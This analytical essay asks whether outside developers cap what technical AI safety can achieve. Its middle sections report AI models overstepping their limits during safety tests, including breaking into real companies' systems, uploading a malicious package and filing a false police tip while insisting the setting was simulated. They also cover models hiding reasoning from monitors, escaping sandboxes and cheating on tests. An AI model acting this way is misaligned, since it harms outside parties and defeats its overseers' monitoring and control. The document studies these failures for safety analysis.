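# Do actors outside the research community set the limits of technical AI safety work?

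## What does the claim say?

Technical AI safety work is research and engineering meant to make artificial intelligence do what people intend and cause no serious harm. It includes training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and safeguards against misuse. The people who do it can directly apply their findings only to systems that they or their employers build. Other companies and states also build AI, with different aims and different views of how much risk is acceptable. Some researchers conclude that these other developers limit what safety work can achieve more than the difficulty of the research does.

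### The fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned in January 1939 that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals. He said he would cable if they decided anything. The letter survives in the two men's correspondence.

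Agreement was hard to reach even within one university. According to Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, first responded, "Nuts!" Fermi called the chance of a chain reaction remote and put it at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. In March the Columbia physicists detected the neutrons, and Fermi was outvoted and agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold their papers back. By then Joliot's group, which had received no cable, had published the same discovery in *Nature*.

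In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart reconstructed what followed. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. But Joliot answered that he would publish now. On 22 April *Nature* carried his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and Weart credits that paper with setting off official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

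Joliot's group had understandable reasons for publishing. They thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and expected others to publish if they did not. They also needed the credit to get funding for work on nuclear power. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question.

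Later attempts at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940 Columbia's physics chairman persuaded Fermi to withhold his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. German scientists later got that number wrong, gave up on carbon for their reactors and turned to deuterium, which they could never get enough of. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send American fission papers to a screening committee, and the leaks largely stopped. Secrecy was easier by then partly because of the war and partly because one rule now covered every author in the country. The parallel with AI is limited, because Szilard was asking others to keep quiet, whereas a safety researcher usually has a method to offer them.

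### Terms and premises

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is one part of technical safety work. Those goals need not be good, which is why the essay *Alignment is not enough* calls alignment "value-free". If the person controlling an aligned system wants to do harm, the system will help. *Governance* covers the laws, agreements, institutions and commitments that shape what developers and states do with AI. An *outside actor* is a company, state, group or person who builds or modifies advanced AI and is not bound by safety researchers' choices. Joliot was a friendly outside actor in this sense.

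The argument then runs as follows.

1. Safety researchers control only the systems that they or their employers build.
2. Outside actors can build systems of comparable power.
3. Some of those systems will be unsafe.
4. One unsafe system can harm everyone, including people who took every care.
5. So once the careful developers have made their own systems safe, the remaining risk depends on governing the outside actors.

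The pseudonymous blogger dynomight sums this up in a short story in *The second system problem*. A careful person solves the very hard problem of building a harmless AI. A sloppy person admires it and builds another AI without the precautions, and everybody dies.

An outside actor may build an unsafe system because it doesn't know the right methods, is in a race, or wants to do harm. It may also refuse to accept the *safety tax*, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. The premise about harm to everyone is harder to satisfy, because most AI failures so far have hurt particular people. The argument therefore applies fully only to systems that could cause a catastrophe.

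Even if all four premises are true, they show that outside actors are a source of risk, not that only governance can reduce that risk. Safety methods might become so cheap or useful that outside actors adopt them without being forced to. Or a safe AI might protect people from unsafe ones. dynomight doubts this second possibility, because an AI slowed or restricted by its safety measures would lose to a rival without them, unless it had a commanding lead or stopped everyone else from building their own. The conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which logic alone can't establish, that neither possibility is good enough.

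### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the probability that a given developer's system causes a catastrophe within some fixed period, and suppose that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. The world gets through the period only if every developer does, so

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The figures below are invented, purely to illustrate how the formula behaves with ten developers.

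| Case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All ten at 2% | 18.3% |
| Six use a method that halves their risk, four stay at 2% | 13.2% |
| Six use a perfect method, four stay at 2% | 7.8% |
| Six use a perfect method, the other four come down to 1% | 3.9% |

Research by the six cannot lower the total risk below 7.8% as long as the other four ignore the results. But research took more than ten points off the total before reaching that floor, so a field that has not yet reached it still has plenty to do. The floor depends on how dangerous the outside actors are. If the four run a risk of 10% each, the total starts at 41.9%, and eliminating the risk from the six lowers it only to 34.4%.

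These figures depend heavily on two assumptions, that the developers fail independently and that the risk covers a single period. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed method, they may fail together, and in the extreme case the total risk is 2% instead of 18.3%. Correcting the shared method would then remove the whole risk, provided all ten adopted the correction. Over more than one period, the risk grows. A floor of 7.8% per decade, if nothing changed, would compound to about 33% over five decades.

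### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have names for situations like this. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, and economists usually assume that its total supply is the sum of what each person contributes. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other rules. In a weakest-link problem, the total is the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In a best-shot problem, it is the largest, as when any one person's effort might secure a prize that everybody needs.

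Under the formula above, AI safety is a weakest-link problem only when one developer is far more dangerous than the rest. The log of the probability of getting through the period is a sum of one term per developer, so among ten equally risky developers, everyone's care counts the same. But if nine developers each pose a 0.1% risk and a tenth poses a 30% risk, the total risk is 30.6%, and shutting down the nine would reduce it only to 30%.

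People tend to contribute too little to public goods, but Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and larger under best-shot. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution decides the outcome, so nobody can rely on someone else's effort to make up for their own lack of it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this pattern. One might infer that even careless AI developers will meet the standard out of self-interest.

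That inference requires each developer to want the good enough to contribute their own share. Hirshleifer's example is a community in a disaster, where everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a developer in a different position, who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With a world population of eight billion, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, and nearly all of the loss falls on other people. A developer who doubts the danger has even less reason to match the others.

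Discovering safety methods is closer to a best-shot problem, since one group's good idea can serve anyone who copies it. If so, Hirshleifer's result predicts that the world will underinvest most in discovery. That is a reason to fund technical work even if the laggards determine the outcome.

### Three readings

The claim that outside actors set the limit may mean that technical work is useless without governance, or that technical work is necessary but not sufficient. It may also mean that, at present, one more person or dollar reduces risk more in governance than in technical work.

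If the claim means that research is useless, it doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because in the example research alone cut the risk by more than half. To defend that reading, one has to add that research makes the outside actors more dangerous or brings more of them into the field. Research is also useful to governments, which can order developers to stop without it but can't require them to use a method that nobody has invented.

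The claim that technical work is not sufficient follows almost immediately from the premises. It is also a weak claim, compatible with putting nearly all available effort into research. *Alignment is not enough* takes exactly this position and assumes that alignment is necessary. Safety engineers reached a similar view of other technologies long ago. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter that applies their tradition to AI, treats safety as a property of the machine, users and institutions together, so design choices about the model alone cannot secure it.

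Only the marginal reading can guide what to do next, and it is the hardest to establish. It requires estimating how much risk still comes from the willing developers and how far a given effort could influence the unwilling ones. The second estimate is easy to forget, but if nothing could influence outside actors, the next dollar would be better spent elsewhere even if they accounted for most of the remaining risk. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions the common assumption that coordination to limit the risk is infeasible, so the second estimate is also in dispute.

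### Critch, Casper and a reply

In *Safety isn’t safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against the idea that some technical work is safe no matter who uses it. An AI that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building an unsafe AI. Companies also quickly use any improvement in making AI follow instructions to ship products faster, so alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer. Critch asks researchers to work out who will use their results and for what, but he does not tell them to stop.

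This supports the view that technical work is not sufficient. The table held the outside actors' risk fixed while the six improved, but on Critch's account an advance by the six can raise the others' risk. The net effect then depends on which danger is larger. If accidents with AI that nobody can control are a much bigger threat than obedient AI in the wrong hands, better obedience still lowers the total risk.

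Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard's school of public policy, made a stronger claim in 2025. He argued that alignment could be enough only if AI's wider effects on society caused no catastrophe and the people controlling AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He pointed out that nuclear weapons do what their owners want and still endanger the world.

Casper gave an example from AI in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data and users' requests, and banned offenders. Casper has looked for evidence that any online community consistently used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual sexual images, and found none. Stable Diffusion, a comparable system that anyone could download, came out that August, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Such images have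 since become easy to make. This is good evidence that one developer's precautions do not protect people from the next developer's system. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the harm, though grave, fell on individual victims.

Casper also told Shapira that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. His main reason is the Jevons paradox. More efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people ran them more, and a lower risk per system might similarly lead companies to build more powerful systems sooner. He finds this plausible but offers no measurement of it. He still doesn't think all technical safety work is useless. He puts about half his own effort into it, chiefly into safeguards that survive tampering in *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters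 for anyone to run or alter. These safeguards stay with the model wherever it is used, including by outside actors.

An alignment researcher answered Casper's 2025 argument with a comparison from biology. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under inadequate containment, but that doesn't make inventing high-containment methods a waste of time. Some people should invent the methods and make them cheap, others should press laboratories to use them, and others should argue that the riskiest research should not happen at all. For AI, the researcher argued, avoiding extinction means either never building superintelligence, or both finding adequate practices and getting every relevant party to follow them, all of which are hard.

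Casper agreed that high-containment methods are good to have. He replied that his complaint was about how much attention alignment gets from the leading companies and their allies, which he considers more than its usefulness justifies. The remaining disagreement was largely technical. Casper thinks it more likely than not that alignment methods are already good enough for safety, while his critic expects future systems to be much harder to align than today's. If Casper is right, the six careful developers in the example already pose almost no risk, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other four, whereas on his critic's view the six still pose substantial risk.

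## How safe can willing developers make their own systems?

Casper's disagreement with his critic is partly about facts that developers can check. If today's alignment methods are good enough, the most careful companies should be able to show that their own models behave well. The best recent evidence suggests that nobody can do this yet. It comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests *frontier models*, those at or near the highest capability so far.

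### Break-ins during safety tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can hack. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and a target machine, from which it has to retrieve a secret string. They switch off the cyberattack safeguards included in Anthropic's products. In several exercises built by one outside partner, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven such runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, in which four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

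In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package meant for its fictional target. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

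In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. By September, experiments had changed the company's view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

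The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

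Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 showed more of the recklessness. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model stopped its attack once it had worked out that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most replays of that run.

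These tests ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. It found no sign that the models hid their actions, worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Its tests also suggest that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Claude would attack someone in ordinary use.

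It is much better evidence about what Anthropic knew. Its pre-release audits had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. Testers had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic later searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one from January, which the company discovered only after finding more transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

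Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents. In one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating in their reasoning that the environment was simulated, which was true of the recreation.

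Other organisations had similar trouble. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses an incident of its own, in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acted against real people in a small number of runs, beyond anything their task called for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and notes that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake does not explain that case.

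Anthropic had judged the behaviour in its September report unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described problems in a wider range of work. For example, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases far less severe than the earlier behaviour, with minimal effects on the outside world.

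One incident took a long time to surface. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later.

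### Can developers watch their models instead?

A developer who can't guarantee a model's behaviour may still be able to catch misbehaviour in time. Usually, a second AI monitors the first by reviewing its actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, a long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, where a monitor can read it. The paper called this a useful but fragile opportunity. OpenAI later offered some reassurance in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A model that can't control what it writes will have trouble keeping incriminating steps out of its chain of thought.

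Both of these protections are weakening. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might erode. By December, AISI had measurements from its own tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

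*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology, reports that AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before it could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

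In another experiment, AISI instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The results show that the same kind of monitor gives less protection against newer models, but they do not measure how likely a released product is to escape from a well-built environment.

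OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers call the measures imperfect. But if the findings hold, some of the loss of monitorability comes from improvements that developers are paying for, so a developer can't simply fix it as a separate fault.

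Monitoring still works in many cases, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, so the monitor classified the break-in as causing no real harm. Anthropic's staff had made much the same error in July.

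### Known failures and unknown ones

Developers are much better at removing a failure once they can measure it. Anthropic found that frontier models would resort to blackmail in invented workplace scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress on those tests. But later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe four more kinds of failure, including cases where an agent altered records or hid a code change. Researchers collect such cases to give developers specific failures to measure and build safeguards against.

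Anthropic has since also built a test to measure how often models show the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 break-in. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rates among the released models tested. Adding more alignment exercises to a model's training lowered the rate, which may explain part of the improvement. The company's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope.

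But Anthropic wrote these tests only after the break-in. It thinks its testing probably has other gaps, and it describes the larger task of building tests that are representative of how a model behaves in real use as an open research problem. A developer can therefore reduce the failures it has identified without learning how many others remain.

### More capable systems

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a simple way to think about the future in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They define a gap

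G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and the second for people's combined ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and the authors point out that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

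AISI judged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing risk. This suggests that the gap is widening, but the remaining safety margin is unknown. Testing may also become less informative. According to Phoenix Technology, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. The better a model is at telling a test from real use, the less a good test result reveals about what it will do after release.

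This uncertainty allows very different forecasts. Much of the evidence fits Casper's view that current alignment methods are probably good enough. The serious incidents happened with safeguards off, the models stuck to their assigned tasks, and newer models did better in Anthropic's recreations. None of the damage was close to catastrophic. But most of this evidence is about present systems, and his critic was worried about future ones.

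Some behaviour in today's models gives the critic grounds for concern. AISI has used a monitor to look for models cheating on its tests, and it treats the monitor's count as a lower bound because some attempts may be missed. In one exercise that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

Cheating on a test is very different from causing a catastrophe, though, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps. The present evidence is therefore not enough to predict that future systems will escape control, or to be confident that present methods will keep working.

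The claim about outside actors depends on willing developers being able to make their systems safe and to know that they have done so, not on either forecast being right. At present, developers can't be sure that they can do either. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI says, "Alignment is not solved". Anthropic calls the subject "unsettled science" and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown.

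The table shows how much this matters in the example of ten developers who each pose a 2% risk. It gives the total risk for methods of different quality, again using invented numbers and assuming that failures are independent.

| The method removes | Six developers use it | All ten use it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a developer's risk | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| 90% of it | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| All of it | 7.8% | 0% |

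Unless the method is perfect, some risk remains even when everyone adopts it. If the method removes only half of the risk, perfecting it for the six developers who use it lowers the total more than persuading the other four to use it as it is. If it already removes 90%, persuading the other four lowers the total far more. Casper's view corresponds to rows near the bottom of the table, and his critic's expectations for future systems correspond to rows nearer the top. A careful developer can't determine which of them is right with any test available in 2026.

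## Who else builds advanced AI, and what do they want from it?

The ten developers in the example differ only in how much risk they pose. Real outside actors also differ in what they can build, how soon they can build it and what they want it for.

For a careful company, the nearest outside actors are its direct competitors. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models within four weeks of each other. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on many benchmarks (standard tests of ability), the models scored about 154, 150 and 152 respectively, with overlapping margins of error. Even if every country except the United States had stopped building AI that winter, a company with a costly new safety method would still have faced two similarly capable rivals that were free not to use it.

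Chinese developers follow some months behind, and they are separate actors with different goals. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, noted that a growing number of Chinese companies had built models that ranked among the best Chinese and open-weight models. China Daily, a state newspaper, made the same point eleven months later in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Not all of these companies want to build the most capable model. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and Beijing's policies have pushed many of them to compete on other kinds of progress.

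It is harder to tell how advanced the AI used by militaries and intelligence services is, because no public index ranks their models. A Brookings comparison of Chinese and American strategies notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. The American military has relied at least partly on commercial models, which led to its conflict with Anthropic.

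People who modify open-weight models need much less money than any of these actors, because someone else has already paid for the training. They can start from the best published model. They may want a medical assistant in their own language or a tool for breaking into computers, and the original developer usually can't find out which.

A thief who copies a company's unpublished weights starts level with that company, but still needs chips to run the model and can't learn how to train the next one from the weights alone. A reply to Abu Baker's *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) points out that in the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind before such a theft and two months behind afterwards, with a shortage of chips slowing its progress. Those figures are guesses, and no comparable measurement exists for real thefts.

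### Measuring the lag

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, with a method borrowed from the marking of exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then looked up when the leading American models had reached DeepSeek's level, and CAISI (2026) put the answer at about eight months earlier.

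DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

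| Period or model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models behind American ones, Epoch's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the most capable models, Epoch's index | 3 months on average |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones, Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Behind American models, CAISI's tests | 8 months |
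| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Behind American models, Epoch's index | 6 months |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by four months in early 2026, while CAISI's figure was eight months for what was then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The last row comes from the same reply to Abu Baker, according to which an American model had first passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 162 exactly six months earlier. Still, the table does not show the gap steadily closing. The recent lags all fall within the range that Epoch measured between 2023 and 2025.

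Reports of near-parity mostly use other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. However, a gap of a few percentage points can amount to many months, as the GPQA-Diamond scores show. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed.

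A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes published results on hacking ability, which bears more directly on catastrophic risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never became able to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

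But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. On these figures, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have roughly half a year before a comparable model is available to download.

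The lag in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates roughly seven times as much and a lead of six to nine months. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. The rest of the world is further behind. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that the US and China together outspend all other countries.

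Parrack argues that this advantage in computing power will matter more as AI improves. A country with more computing power can run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments at once, so the gap between the countries' best models could widen even if Chinese engineers are just as good. A wider gap would only modestly ease the concern behind the weakest-link argument, because an unsafe system may be able to do great harm without having the most computing power in the world.

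### Catching up by distillation

One way to close the gap is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer first writes a large set of questions and tasks, often in areas where its own model is weak. It sends them to the stronger model, through ordinary paid accounts if the owner sells access, and saves the replies. It throws out the bad ones, for instance by running any computer code to see whether it works. Then it trains its own model, the student, to give the same replies. In symbols, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

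L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ),

where x is a question, y is the stronger model's reply, and p is the probability that the student would write that reply.

The student's developer saves money because somebody else has already paid for the trial and error of finding out what a good reply looks like. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. The student also learns little about subjects the stronger model won't discuss. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This would be plausible if the American models had refused most requests for attack code, but nobody has shown that distillation is the cause.

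OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. AI companies everywhere use this technique, often to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and no law forbids it as such. The American complaint is about copying without permission, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

It is uncertain how much distillation helps China stay close to the United States in AI. Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of export controls for the narrow gap, and says that acting against both could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion.

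Recent delays are better evidence than the company's own assertion. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is accurate, Z.AI had at least one other way to make progress.

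This dispute affects safety policy as well as commerce. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. A developer that relies heavily on copying would slow down too, because it would have less to copy, whereas one with its own chips, data and ideas would keep going. To the extent that outside actors rely on copying, the most careful companies have some influence over them through the pace at which they release models.

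### Careless, unconvinced or opposed

An outside actor might build unsafe AI for different reasons, and knowing what it can build doesn't tell us which one applies. It may want the same safe system as the researchers but make mistakes. It may doubt that the danger is real. Or it may understand the danger and want to use AI for something the researchers reject. An outside observer may not be able to tell these cases apart, because all of them can produce the same unsafe model.

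Careless actors are the easiest to help. They will accept a good method if someone explains it and it doesn't cost too much. They also benefit from independent tests that catch what they missed. Anthropic was one such actor when its misconfigured exercises let Claude break into real companies' systems.

An actor who doubts the danger has no reason to adopt a safeguard, however well it works. An introduction to AI policy by AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on the subject, lists misjudgment as a cause of dangerous releases and notes that consequences are hard to assess in advance. Convincing demonstrations of the danger may change such an actor's mind. If they don't, a government can impose penalties that make the safeguard worthwhile even to someone who thinks it pointless.

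Better methods and evidence will not persuade someone who objects to the goal. If an intelligence service wants AI for mass surveillance, a more reliable and obedient model suits it well. People who oppose the surveillance then have to bargain with the service, outvote it, take it to court or withhold the technology.

Public statements don't support classing American companies as careless about safety and Chinese ones as opposed to it. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, signed the voluntary safety commitments that governments gathered at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both the American and Chinese governments have expressed concern about AI's risks.

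Statements are easy to make, but the Chinese company Moonshot sold a model, Kimi K3, that would help with hacking. This doesn't show whether Moonshot overlooked the problem, thought it minor or decided that stronger safeguards weren't worth adding. American officials tend to assume the worst. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead, which does little about a model that people can already download.

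### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest public dispute over how AI may be used took place in the United States. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

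Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

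The government had a serious argument. The central point, as summarised in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. A commander who depends on a model in battle has good reason to worry about what its maker might block or change. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove the officials who give the orders but not the managers of a software company. A company with much worse values than Anthropic's could also use the same kind of veto.

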